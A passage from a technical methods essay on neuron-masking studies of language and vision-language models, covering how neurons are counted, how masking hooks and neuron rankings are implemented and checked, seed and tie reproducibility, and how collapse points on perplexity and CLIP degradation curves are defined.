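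|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 62.2 million | 540,672 | 115.1 | 491,520 | 126.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 125.4 million | 1,089,536 | 115.1 | 1,060,864 | 118.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 226.2 million | 1,966,080 | 115.1 | 1,835,008 | 123.3 |

The ratio is the same each time for outputs but not for inputs. The figure 115 is most likely a number of tokens, with each neuron counted once for every token in a text.

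Two other models support this reading. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but its implied total is 0.9% larger, which matches a text of 116 tokens instead of 115. DeepSeek's tokenizer, unlike Qwen's, adds a BOS token, which would account for the difference. The stated length of the calibration text is 30 tokens, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

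The choice of count changes the best-known share in the study, three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct:

| What counts as a neuron | Total | Share made up by three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Every module output at every token (as published) | 1.15 billion | 2.6 in a billion |
| Every module output | 9.9 million | 0.3 in a million |
| Every entry of h | 2.4 million | 1.3 in a million |
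| Every entry of y | 655,360 | 4.6 in a million |

Three neurons are a tiny share on any count, but the published figure is about 1,800 times smaller than the one for down-projection outputs.

Lu and colleagues report that the 1,200 gate neurons whose masking broke InstructBLIP are 0.17 millionths of the model. That figure divides the number of neurons by the model's 7 billion weights. But masking one gate neuron makes 12,288 weights useless (a row each of W_gate and W_up and a column of W_down). Counted by weights, the attack disabled about 0.2% of the model.

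In the same study, InstructBLIP stopped describing images correctly after losing 0.33% to 1.63% of the neurons in its Q-Former, which passes image information to the language model. In the language model, collapse took the loss of 0.3% to 3.0% of gate neurons and 0.8% to 11% of down-projection neurons. The share of neurons needed to cause failure is therefore not clearly smaller in the language model than in the Q-Former. The failures differ in kind, however, since masking the Q-Former barely changed perplexity.

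Ji and colleagues define a neuron as a row or a column of any attention or feed-forward matrix, which allows more than one total. They report 1,245,184 neurons for Llama-3.1-8B, which is consistent with a count that includes the up-projection's outputs and the down-projection's inputs but excludes the gate. Output j of the up-projection and input j of the down-projection then count as two neurons, although zeroing either has the same effect.

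In their random-masking control on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture, 10% of the neurons was 144,064, which implies a total of about 1.44 million. The difference is consistent with counting inputs instead of outputs for two of the attention matrices, which have 1,024 outputs but 4,096 inputs. A study should publish the total for each matrix and the indices of the neurons it masked, so that others can convert its figures to their own count.

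### What replaces the value, and at which tokens

Zero is the usual replacement for a masked neuron's activation, but it can be far from any value the neuron normally takes. The alternatives are mean replacement, which uses the neuron's average over some set of inputs, and resampling, which copies its value from a run on another input.

These three positions are equivalent only when the replacement value is zero. Suppose a gate neuron takes the values 10 and −10 equally often. Its mean is zero, so mean replacement at the gate's output switches the neuron off. After SiLU the two values are about 10 and 0, so mean replacement at that position leaves the neuron at a constant value of about 5.

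Ji and colleagues tested several replacement values for the critical neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used each neuron's average over a whole response and its value at the first generated token, each taken from four different prompts. Accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks every time, as it did with zero masking.

Replacing each critical neuron with a random one from the same matrix also reduced accuracy to zero, and raised perplexity on WikiText-2 to about 4,300, compared with 879 under zero masking. The collapse in accuracy therefore does not require masking with zeros, but the choice of replacement value affects a curve based on perplexity.

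Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing massive activations with their averages did no harm. The results are compatible because the averages differ. Sun and colleagues replaced only the massive values, at the tokens where they occur, whereas Ji and colleagues used one constant for a whole response.

The neuron discussed earlier has a value of 2,622 on one of 30 tokens and 0.2 on each of the others, so its average is about 88. Replacing every value with 88 removes 97% of the large value and raises the others to 440 times their original size. A protocol that specifies mean replacement must also specify which inputs and tokens go into the average.

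The choice between masking a neuron at every token and masking it at one also matters when the replacement value is zero. In a 2,000-token text, masking at every token changes 2,000 values. If the neuron matters only because of a massive activation on the first token, changing that value alone might do nearly all the damage.

Qin and colleagues identify a neuron by layer and index alone, which suggests that they masked it at every token. But their totals seem to count each token separately. If their ranked list did too, the code must have either merged a neuron's entries for different tokens before masking or masked the neuron only at the token where it scored highly. These are different attacks, but a paper could describe either as masking "three neurons".

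Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, so a neuron has no value for tokens not sent to its block. A researcher averaging over tokens must decide whether to count the missing values as zeros or leave them out.

Zero was the most damaging of the values that Qin and colleagues tried when they multiplied the seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by a constant:

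| Multiplier | −5 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 189 | 25.8 | 3,850,000 | 2,190 | 6.09 | 5.52 | 5.54 | 1,300 |

Reversing the sign of all seven neurons did far less harm than zeroing them, even though a reversed value is further from the original than zero is. This makes more sense if the model needs these values to be large in magnitude than if the neurons carry precise information.

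### Before or after normalization

A model could need large values because of normalization. Before each attention and feed-forward part, most current models rescale the residual stream with a step called RMSNorm. For a vector with d entries,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k^2}}$$

where γ_i is a weight set during training. Every entry is divided by the same number, so one very large entry makes all the others small.

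If one entry of a 4,096-entry vector is 2,622 and the rest are 0.2, RMS normalization divides every entry by about 41, which shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.005. A hook that zeroes the large entry before normalization lowers the divisor to 0.2, so the ordinary entries become about 1, about 200 times their size without the hook. Reversing the sign of the large entry leaves the divisor unchanged. A hook that zeroes the same entry after normalization leaves the others at 0.005, and the large value remains in the residual stream for later layers.

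Qin and colleagues reject explanations based on scale, partly because they measured no change in "RMSNorm values" after masking, but they do not define that term. Before multiplication by γ, the output of RMSNorm has a root mean square of almost exactly 1 whatever the input, so a hook that measured the root mean square there would find no change even if the divisor had fallen 200-fold.

They also removed the normalization from one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and perplexity after masking remained above 66,000 in every case. This test is also inconclusive, because they give no perplexity for the altered models without masking, and removing a normalization step alone could do serious damage.

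Some models, including Gemma 3, also normalize the output of the feed-forward part before adding it to the residual stream. In these models, masking y_i before the normalization removes that coordinate and rescales the others.

When they load a model, some interpretability libraries, such as TransformerLens, can also multiply each γ into the matrix that follows it. The model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding, but a hook placed after normalization reads values without γ. Zero masking still works at that hook, but a ranking by size can change, and an average saved from one version of the model is wrong for the other.

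For models that use LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the entries, the library can adjust the weights so that the entries of each layer's output average zero. Zeroing y_i in the adjusted model then has the same effect as setting it to the average of y in the original.

### Hooks that miss their target

A hook can also fail without an error message. In PyTorch, which most of these experiments use, a hook runs when the program calls a module normally. Code that calls the module's internal function directly, or passes the module's weights to a combined routine, skips the hook.

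Compilation causes a similar problem. PyTorch can translate a model into faster code the first time the model runs and reuse that code afterwards. A hook added later may have no effect, which leaves the degradation curve flat and makes the model appear very robust. It is safest to attach the hooks before compiling, or not to compile at all.

Some models combine the gate and up-projection in one matrix. Phi-3-mini, one of the models that Qin and colleagues tested, has a single matrix with 16,384 outputs, the first 8,192 for the gate and the rest for the up-projection. Outputs 400 and 8,592 therefore both feed entry 400 of h, and a script that looks up the two matrices by their separate names won't find them.

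When software divides a matrix between processors, each hook reads only its own processor's part. With four processors, each would hold 2,752 of LLaVA's 11,008 gate neurons. A hook that masks local entry 400 on every processor masks four neurons (400, 3,152, 5,904 and 8,656), but the experimenter counts only one.

At the down-projection, each processor computes a partial sum for all 4,096 outputs, and the software then adds the partial sums. A hook that runs before the addition reads only one processor's partial sum for y_i, and masking on one processor removes only that partial sum. Placing whole layers on different processors causes neither problem.

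### A test for the hook

The algebra at the start of this section provides a way to check a hook. Zeroing a gate neuron should give the same result as deleting a column of W_down from the stored weights, and zeroing a down-projection output should give the same result as deleting a row. The following test compares the two for a Llama-type model in PyTorch:

```python
import copy, torch

@torch.no_grad()
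def test_hooks(model, ids, layer, i, j):
    run = lambda m: m(ids, use_cache=False).logits
    mlp = lambda m: m.model.layers[layer].mlp

    def zero(k):
        def hook(module, inputs, output):
            output = output.clone()
            output[..., k] = 0
            return output
        return hook

    base = run(model)
    for site, k in (("gate_proj", j), ("down_proj", i)):
        edited = copy.deepcopy(model)
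        W = mlp(edited).down_proj.weight
        if site == "gate_proj":
            W[:, k] = 0    # delete column j
        else:
            W[k, :] = 0    # delete row i

        handle = getattr(mlp(model), site).register_forward_hook(zero(k))
        masked = run(model)
        handle.remove()

        assert torch.equal(masked, run(edited))  # same weights removed
        assert not torch.equal(masked, base)     # mask had an effect
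        assert torch.equal(run(model), base)     # model restored
```

The first check fails if the hook is in the wrong place or uses the wrong index, the second if the hook never ran, and the last if the mask still applies after the experimenter removes the hook. If the down-projection has a bias, a constant added to each output, the edited copy must also have entry i of the bias set to zero.

A two-layer model with random weights is enough for this test, so it can run in seconds on an ordinary computer in evaluation mode and FP32. The experimenter should then repeat the test on the full model with the experiment's compilation settings and processors. The two calculations may round differently in that setup, so the comparison needs a small tolerance, and the chosen neuron's effect must be well above that tolerance.

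If the experiment masks a neuron at only one token, the predictions at earlier tokens can also be used to check the hook. These models process text from left to right, so masking a neuron at the tenth token must leave the predictions at the first nine exactly as they were. If those change, the hook is masking more tokens than it should.

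## Ranking neurons: seeds, sampled data and ties

A working hook masks neurons in ranked order, and that order depends partly on chance, through random noise, the choice of images or how the software breaks ties.

### How the scores work

Qin and colleagues score a neuron s by how much its value changes when they disturb the input:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s(x)-A_s(x+\alpha\,\varepsilon_i)\right|$$

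Here x is the set of starting vectors for the text, A_s is the neuron's value, and each ε_i is a fresh set of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They set the noise scale α to 5 and the number of noisy copies K to 100.

Most entries in a Llama model's starting vectors are far smaller than 1, so noise this strong overwhelms the text. In effect, the score compares the model's response to a passage with its response to nearly random vectors. A neuron that has a large, steady value on ordinary text but not on noise will score highly whatever the passage.

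Lu and colleagues add no noise. They average over M images, with M = 300 for each category:

$$I(s)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a_{s,i}}\right|^{\beta}\,|a_{s,i}|$$

In this formula, a_{s,i} is the neuron's value on image i, and the derivative (the gradient) measures how strongly the model's error L_i responds to a small change in that value. They call the exponent α, but it appears here as β to avoid confusion with the noise scale above. They set β to 0 for LLaVA, which leaves only the average size of the value, and to 1 for InstructBLIP.

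With β = 1, the score estimates how much the error would change if the neuron's value went to zero. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly between the current value and zero, which is probably untrue for the most important neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as described above, shrinking the critical neurons by a fifth did no harm, but zeroing them broke the model. The gradient is measured at the current value, where the error is barely changing, so it can give such neurons a low score.

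This would explain another result from Qin and colleagues. On three models of about 70B parameters, they compared their own ranking with rankings by gradient size and by activation size. Masking up to 1,000 neurons from either of the other two rankings raised perplexity only modestly.

The comparison between LLaVA and InstructBLIP is also somewhat doubtful, because only InstructBLIP's ranking used gradients, and a poor ranking makes a model look robust. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons by size alone would show how much of the gap between the two models comes from the ranking score.

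The failure of the activation-size ranking is harder to explain, because ranking by size was enough to break LLaVA with five neurons. Qin and colleagues say this ranking uses "activation values". If their code kept the signs, a neuron with a very large negative value would be at the bottom instead of the top.

### Tests of the settings and the text

Qin and colleagues varied α and K separately on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With K fixed at 100, the number of critical neurons fluctuated until α reached 5, then stayed at 7 up to the largest α tested, about 8. With α fixed at 5, the number fluctuated until K passed 80, then settled at 7 up to the largest K tested, about 125.

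Their chosen settings are therefore at the edge of the stable range for α and not far inside it for K. They show this for one model, and another might need more noise or more copies. The test of K is also weaker than it looks if every run started from the same seed. In that case, the run with K = 100 probably reused all the noise from the run with K = 80 and added 20 copies, so the two results would tend to agree.

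They also claim that the method finds identical critical neurons in any text of more than 10 tokens. Two tests support this:

| | Length test | Text and language test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| Texts | One story in versions of 1 to 40 tokens, written with the chatbot Grok 3 | Eight short passages, each in English and in one of four other languages |
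| Critical neurons found | 7 in every version of 10 tokens or more | 3 in all 16 cases |

Both models have the same architecture, and the main results for all 21 models come from a single passage. More importantly, the published results of both tests give the number of critical neurons but not their identities, so two texts could each lead to three neurons with none in common. The claim may well be true, since heavy noise makes the score less dependent on the text, and Lu and colleagues found the same neurons in LLaVA for all ten categories of photograph. Publishing each neuron's layer and index for each text would settle it.

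Qin and colleagues also masked the same neurons in related versions of a model. In the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, for example, masking the three neurons found in the instruction-tuned version raised perplexity from 5.50 to about 51,000. The damage therefore carries over between versions, but ranking the base version from scratch might still produce a different list.

For InstructBLIP, it is unclear how much the ranking depends on the images. Lu and colleagues describe rankings for each object category but also say that they ranked neurons "across all image categories". The wide range of collapse points could come partly from differences between the lists if each category had its own, but it comes entirely from the test images if all ten categories shared one list.

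### When two neurons swap places

Suppose neuron A has a higher true score than neuron B, where the true score is the average over an unlimited number of noisy copies. The gap between the two is d. In any one copy, the difference between their changes varies around d with standard deviation σ. Averaging over K independent copies reduces this spread to the standard error, σ/√K. For large K the average is roughly normal, so the chance that B comes out ahead is

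$$P(\text{swap})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{K}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Swaps are likely when the gap is small compared with the standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies.

For example, suppose neuron A has a true score of 52 and neuron B has a true score of 50. Each neuron's change has a standard deviation of 10, and the two changes are independent, so σ = √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1.

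| Noisy copies (K) | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.2% |

At K = 100, two laboratories using different noise would rank A and B in different orders about 14% of the time. A single run would need about 270 copies to have less than a 1% chance of swapping them.

In practice the two neurons don't vary independently, because each noisy copy goes through the whole model and affects both. If their changes had a correlation of 0.8, σ would fall to 6.3 and the chance of a swap at K = 100 would fall to less than 0.1%. A laboratory can calculate σ directly if it saves the change in each copy as well as the average.

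The same formula applies to sampled images, with M in place of K. With 300 images the standard error is about σ/17. A laboratory that saves the score for each image can estimate, without running the model again, how much the list depends on the sample. It draws 300 of the images at random, allowing repeats, ranks the neurons again from the saved scores and counts how many leave the top of the list.

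The effect of a swap depends on where in the ranking it occurs. Swapping two neurons that are both needed for the collapse changes only the perplexities measured before it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapses when four neurons are masked, and masking any three of them gives a perplexity between 15.4 and 30.2, depending on which three. Reordering the four could therefore nearly double the perplexity at the third neuron without moving the collapse point. Swapping the fourth and fifth neurons on the list would move the collapse point.

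Neurons with massive activations score far higher than the rest, so the top of a list is probably stable. Further down, hundreds of thousands of neurons have scores within a narrow range, and their order can easily change. A collapse point of 5 is therefore likely to depend less on the choice of noise or images than a collapse point in the thousands, like InstructBLIP's.

### What a seed fixes

Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes a random number generator as a state that advances with each use, so the random numbers in a neuron experiment depend on all earlier draws. Qin and colleagues report a single seed, which reproduces their noise only if the code makes the same draws in the same order, with the same software and on the same kind of processor.

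Batching can change which random numbers a text gets, even with the same seed. Suppose that each token needs one random number and the generator produces r1, r2, r3 and so on. If a program processes a three-token text and then a five-token text, the first gets r1–r3 and the second gets r4–r8. If another program pads both texts to five tokens and processes them together, the second text gets r6–r10, so its noise is different.

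PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU), according to its official guidance, *Reproducibility* (2026). In an example from the PyTorch forum thread *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated*, the first three numbers generated with seed 10 were −0.60, −1.01 and −0.30 on the CPU and −0.10, 1.68 and −0.27 on the GPU.

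Forum users disagree about whether two different GPUs produce the same numbers. According to a reply in *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, they should if the seed and the PyTorch and CUDA versions match (CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs). The example in that reply draws only one number. Other users found differences in larger draws:

- In *Reproducibility Issue of torch.tensor.exponential_()*, a draw of 126,100 values differed between machines, but one of 97,000 did not.
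- In *Dropout*, dropout on a million values gave different totals on two GPU models, even with every seed fixed.
- In *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*, the problem appeared with 10,241 values, which a participant noticed is one more than 10 × 1,024.

The size of the draws probably explains the disagreement. A GPU divides a large draw among many parallel threads, and the number of threads it can run at once depends on the GPU model, so small draws can match across GPUs even when large ones don't. One noisy copy of a 30-token text in a 70B Llama model needs 30 × 8,192 = 245,760 random numbers, which is more than two of the three differing draws contained.

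One seed also doesn't cover every random number generator. Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own, and PyTorch's documentation recommends seeding them separately, along with the parallel processes that load data. A seed doesn't control calculations that vary without random draws, either. By default, three of PyTorch's four attention routines can give slightly different gradients each time, so a gradient-based ranking can change between runs even with the same seed.

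Many studies nevertheless rely on fixed seeds. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that alter the audio input of audio-video models. They set NumPy's seed to 42 and PyTorch's CUDA seed to 30, and state that these settings give consistent results across runs. However, they used four types of GPU (H200, A100, L40S and A40), depending on availability and memory, and the same seed may produce different numbers on each.

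They also found that success rates were sensitive to random initialization and concluded that fixing the seed was essential for reproducible comparisons. A fixed seed makes a result easier to repeat on the same machine, but if success depends on the seed, a comparison using only one can favor the weaker attack by luck. Repeating their experiments would take a lot of compute, because each attack took 20 to 25 GPU-hours to train. Ranking neurons takes much less. Qin and colleagues' method needs one clean and 100 noisy passes over 30 tokens, or about 3,000 tokens in all.

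The most reliable solution is to save the noise itself. For a 70B Llama model, 100 noisy copies of a 30-token text take up about 98 megabytes in FP32. The following code draws the noise once on the CPU and saves it with the ranked list:

```python
g = torch.Generator(device="cpu").manual_seed(42)
noise = torch.randn(K, n_tokens, width, generator=g)
torch.save(noise, "noise.pt")

# ... load noise.pt, run the model and compute one score per neuron ...

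order = torch.argsort(scores, descending=True, stable=True)
torch.save((order, scores[order]), "ranking.pt")
```

The files matter more than the seed here, because even two types of CPU may produce different numbers from the same seed. A participant in the forum thread *Unreproducible pseudorandomness using CPU* knew of no guarantee that the numbers would match.

A second laboratory can then find out where a difference comes from. If it masks the neurons on the saved list and gets a different curve, the ranking isn't the cause. If it ranks the neurons again using the saved noise and gets a different list, the cause is in the model or the scoring calculation. Repeating the ranking with fresh noise then shows how much the list depends on chance.

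### Rankings without random numbers

Some rankings need no noise or data. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) ranked a network's weights by size, usually within its early layers, and reversed the signs of the largest. Given the same network and settings, this method always selects the same weights.

A second version of their method also uses gradients from a single random input. They repeated it with 10 seeds on five image classifiers, and the share of accuracy lost had a standard deviation of 0.02. That is small relative to the loss itself, but the seeds may still have produced different lists, because two different lists can do equal damage. The loss also had little room to vary in some of the networks, such as ViT-B/16, which lost 99% of its accuracy after four sign changes.

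Even a ranking without random numbers needs a rule for ties. BF16 has only 128 values between 1 and 2, and the same number between 2 and 4, so a matrix with millions of weights must contain many equal ones. Activations can tie too. BF16 values between 2,048 and 4,096 are 16 apart, so 2,618 and 2,622 both round to 2,624. Averaging over many inputs at higher precision separates most such pairs, but scores from a single input can stay tied.

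PyTorch's sorting function keeps tied entries in their original order only if the programmer asks for a stable sort, as in the code above. If the scores start in order of layer and index, a stable sort then orders ties the same way everywhere. Neurons with nearly equal scores can still swap places because rounding differs between processors.

### How many seeds and random controls are enough

Suppose that a fraction r of all seeds would give a different set of critical neurons from the published one. The chance that n new seeds all agree with it is (1 − r)^n. If they do all agree, the largest r that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

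| New seeds, all in agreement | Largest plausible share of seeds that would disagree |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |

Three seeds can reveal a very unstable ranking but provide little evidence that a ranking is stable. Ten seeds would probably reveal a common problem. Thirty are enough to claim that the same neurons nearly always appear, and ranking with thirty seeds takes only about 91,000 tokens with the method of Qin and colleagues.

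Random-neuron controls also need enough trials. If the ranking were no better than a random choice, the chosen set would do more damage than all n random sets with probability 1/(n + 1). A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 random sets, and one at the 1% level needs at least 99. Qin and colleagues used 10 random sets for their 70B models and 100 for three small models. Lu and colleagues report "multiple" trials without giving a number.

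When three chosen neurons multiply perplexity by 2,000 and random ones barely change it, ten trials are convincing enough. More are needed when the effect is smaller, as in this test of attention neurons by Qin and colleagues:

| Model | Unmasked perplexity | 1,000 random attention neurons (average ± standard deviation) | Top 1,000 attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.2 | 28.3 ± 14.8 | 109.3 |
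| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.9 | 28.2 ± 10.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.5 | 14.1 ± 0.2 | 14.8 |

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the top-ranked attention neurons did less damage than an average random set. Without the random sets for comparison, the rise from 17.9 to 24.4 would have looked like evidence that the ranking worked.

An average can also hide rare but severe damage, as in the random up-projection control for the same model (113 ± 191). These figures would be consistent with about a fifth of the trials reaching roughly 500 while the rest barely changed. If so, a control with ten trials would include no severe cases about one time in nine. Publishing every trial, or at least the median and the maximum, would show whether this happened.

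The test that measures the damage must also be sensitive enough. When Galil and colleagues reversed 27 random signs in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, its accuracy on 50 mathematics questions fell from 78% to 70%. That is a difference of four questions, and with so few questions the standard error of each score is about six percentage points. The control shows that random changes don't destroy the model, but not whether they do moderate harm.

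The random neurons should come from the same layers and the same vector as the ranked ones. LLaVA's critical neurons are all in layers 1 and 30, while a random draw from all 32 layers takes most of its neurons from other layers. Comparing the two doesn't show whether those particular neurons matter or whether masking almost any neurons in layers 1 and 30 would have the same effect. Lu and colleagues also chose their random sets only from "non-critical" neurons. This makes little difference for sets of four or five, but for train photographs InstructBLIP's critical set included 11% of all down-projection neurons. A truly random set of that size would contain about 1,600 critical neurons, so excluding them makes random masking look less harmful than it is.

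## Turning masked runs into a degradation curve

Masking neurons in ranked order gives one performance score for each number of neurons masked. The resulting curve and collapse point also depend on which failure rule, scoring text, step size and method of combining runs the researchers choose, so two laboratories can publish different collapse points for the same masked models.

### Two rules for collapse

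Qin and colleagues compare each masked model with the unmasked one. If PPL_k is the perplexity with k neurons masked, their collapse point is the smallest k for which

$$\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_k}{\mathrm{PPL}_0}\ge 1$$

A base-10 logarithm of 1 means a tenfold rise. Lu and colleagues compare each masked model with the one from the previous step. If each step adds Δk neurons, they require

$$\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_k}{\mathrm{PPL}_{k-\Delta k}}\ge 1\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{CLIP}_k\le 22$$

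with both measures averaged over 100 test images. To calculate a CLIP score, the image model CLIP turns the picture and the text into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the published scores of about 30 must be cosines multiplied by 100. Some software multiplies by 2.5 instead, which would make a limit of 22 meaningless.

Suppose that a laboratory masks up to four neurons and gets these perplexities:

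| Neurons masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10 | 25 | 60 | 150 | 400 |
| Ratio to the unmasked model | | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 40 |
| Ratio to the previous step | | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

If the baseline is the unmasked model, perplexity has risen more than tenfold at three neurons, so k* = 3. If the baseline is the previous step, perplexity never rises tenfold, so no collapse is recorded even at 40 times the original perplexity. But if the laboratory masks three neurons at a time, perplexity goes from 10 to 150 in one step, and the perplexity condition for collapse is met at three neurons under either baseline.

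If masking each neuron multiplies perplexity by g, the previous-step rule detects a collapse only when g^Δk is at least 10, where Δk is the number of neurons added per step. At a rise of 1% per neuron, each step must mask at least 232 more neurons. A search in steps of 100, which Lu and colleagues used for InstructBLIP's language model, would therefore never detect this collapse. A search in steps of 500 would detect it at the first step.

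The previous-step rule separates a sudden jump from a slow decline, but a model can fail without a jump. A study can use the baseline rule to determine k* and report the largest single-step rise in perplexity separately. When nearly all of the rise comes in one step, as in LLaVA, the two perplexity conditions agree.

In the published car curves, the perplexity condition determined the collapse point. The CLIP scores for both LLaVA and InstructBLIP were already below the limit one step before the collapse. InstructBLIP's score at that step was about 20, with 1,100 neurons masked. Using the CLIP limit alone would have moved both collapse points at least one step earlier.

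Lu and colleagues chose 22 because earlier research associates scores of 15 to 22 with random pairs of pictures and texts. They add that their collapsed language models all score in this range, but this is weak support because their rule counts a model as collapsed only if it scores 22 or lower.

For the parts of the models that process images, the published experiments use the CLIP limit without the perplexity condition. One result, a score of 22.15 for pencil boxes with 30 neurons masked in InstructBLIP's Q-Former, does not meet this limit. The share masked is 0.33%, the lowest reported for the Q-Former. The next step, 40 neurons, would raise it to at least 0.43%.

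The size of the required rise matters too, as Qin and colleagues found when they varied it for three models:

| Required rise in perplexity | Gemma-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| 100-fold | 3 | 3 | Over 1,000 |
| 1,000-fold | 3 | 3 | Over 1,000 |
| 10^10-fold | 3 | 215 | Over 1,000 |
| 10^20-fold | 3 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |

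The last two thresholds are too strict to be useful. Giving every token equal probability would raise the DeepSeek model's perplexity only about 16,000-fold, so a 10^10-fold rise requires the model to give the correct tokens far less probability than that.

### Which text and which average

Qin and colleagues test for collapse on the same 30-token passage they use for the ranking, then report perplexity on 1,000 samples of other text. A tenfold rise in perplexity over 30 tokens means the product of the token probabilities falls by a factor of 10^30. This could happen if every token became ten times less likely, or if just three tokens each became ten billion times less likely.

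Whether a model counts as collapsed can therefore depend on the evaluation text. Masking 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised perplexity 13.6-fold on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) but only 8.6-fold on C4 (web pages), and only the first increase met the study's threshold for collapse.

How a study averages perplexity over texts can also decide the result. Suppose ten equally long texts each have a perplexity of 10, and masking raises one of them to 10,000. The ordinary average rises about 100-fold, to 1,009. Averaging the logarithms gives a perplexity of about 20, a twofold rise. Lu and colleagues average logarithms in their rule, whereas Qin and colleagues describe their published figures as average perplexities.

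Lu and colleagues are less clear about which text they score. Their formula uses the text that the masked model generates, but their explanation refers to the original model's output. Greedy decoding picks the most probable of V possible tokens, so each chosen token has a probability of at least 1/V. The perplexity of a model's own greedy text therefore can't exceed V, which is about 32,000 for LLaVA, but perplexity on a fixed text has no such limit.

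A model that endlessly repeats "and" with 99% certainty would have a perplexity of 1.01 on its own text, better than the unmasked LLaVA's 2.1 to 3.3. All the masked perplexities that Lu and colleagues report are below 32,000, so they could have been computed on either the masked model's own text or a fixed text. A laboratory can avoid this problem by saving the unmasked model's answers and scoring every masked model on them.

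A degradation curve can also plot the probability of the correct answer instead of perplexity. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while masking its three critical neurons. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. "Paris" was still the most probable token with two masked, so a plot of correct answers would show no damage until the third neuron was masked.

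A benchmark's name doesn't fully describe what its score measures. In the same study, the HumanEval score is the share of answers from which a script can extract code, whether or not the code works. The MGSM score is the share of answers that contain at least two of six signs of mathematical reasoning, such as an arithmetic symbol or the word "therefore". A damaged model could keep a high score on either test while getting every problem wrong.

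### Infinite and undefined scores

Many of the masked perplexities reported above are too large for FP16, and even FP32 can only represent values up to about 3.4 × 10^38. Software usually returns infinity for anything beyond a format's limit, so two models with very different amounts of damage can both have a recorded perplexity of infinity.

Saving the average negative log-probability before taking the exponential avoids most of these overflows. Gemma-7B's perplexity of 6.25 × 10^21 corresponds to an average of 50.2 per token. On this scale, a tenfold rise in perplexity is always an increase of 2.303.

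An arithmetic failure inside the model can also produce an infinite score, and counting the infinite and undefined values in each layer helps detect this. Qin and colleagues did this count for three small models and found no such values in FP16, FP32 or FP64.

After gate masking, LLaVA returned empty answers, so CLIP had no text to score and the result was NaN ("not a number"). Lu and colleagues counted this as zero and reported a 100% fall in the CLIP score. When they masked down-projection neurons, the score stayed defined and fell by 27% to 37%. Much of this difference comes from scoring empty answers as zero, when even nonsense text scores about 20.

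Suppose a model gives empty answers for 40 of 100 images and the other 60 answers score 25 on average. Counting the empty answers as zero gives an average of 15, which is below the limit of 22, while leaving them out gives 25, which is above it. An ordinary average that includes even one NaN is NaN, and in Python `nan <= 22` is false. Code that doesn't handle NaN first can therefore miss a collapse when a model produces no text at all. The results should include a separate column for the number of undefined scores.

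### Step size and the horizontal axis

If a search in steps of 100 first detects a collapse at 1,200 masked neurons, the threshold lies between 1,101 and 1,200, assuming that damage only increases as more neurons are masked. Publishing both ends stops readers from treating 1,200 as exact.

Lu and colleagues masked neurons in steps of 500 in LLaVA's projector, which passes image information to the language model. The projector has only 4,096 neurons, so each step is about 12% of the total. For six of the ten categories of photograph, the CLIP score first fell to the limit at 4,000 masked neurons, the last full step available.

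They also report steps of 500 for LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes the picture first. Six categories reached the limit between 17,500 and 19,500 neurons, and the other four all reached it at exactly 30,000. Four identical results would be a strange coincidence with steps of 500. The search may have skipped from about 20,000 to 30,000, in which case those four results are much less precise than the others.

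Wide steps can also hide where the damage comes from. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) sorted the weights of image classifiers by size and removed them in bands. Removing the largest 10% from two networks reduced their accuracy on a ten-category image task to about 10%, the level of guessing, and retraining didn't restore it. When they split this 10% into narrower bands, only a band around the top 0.1% caused lasting damage. They report no variance estimates, so the exact position of that band is uncertain.

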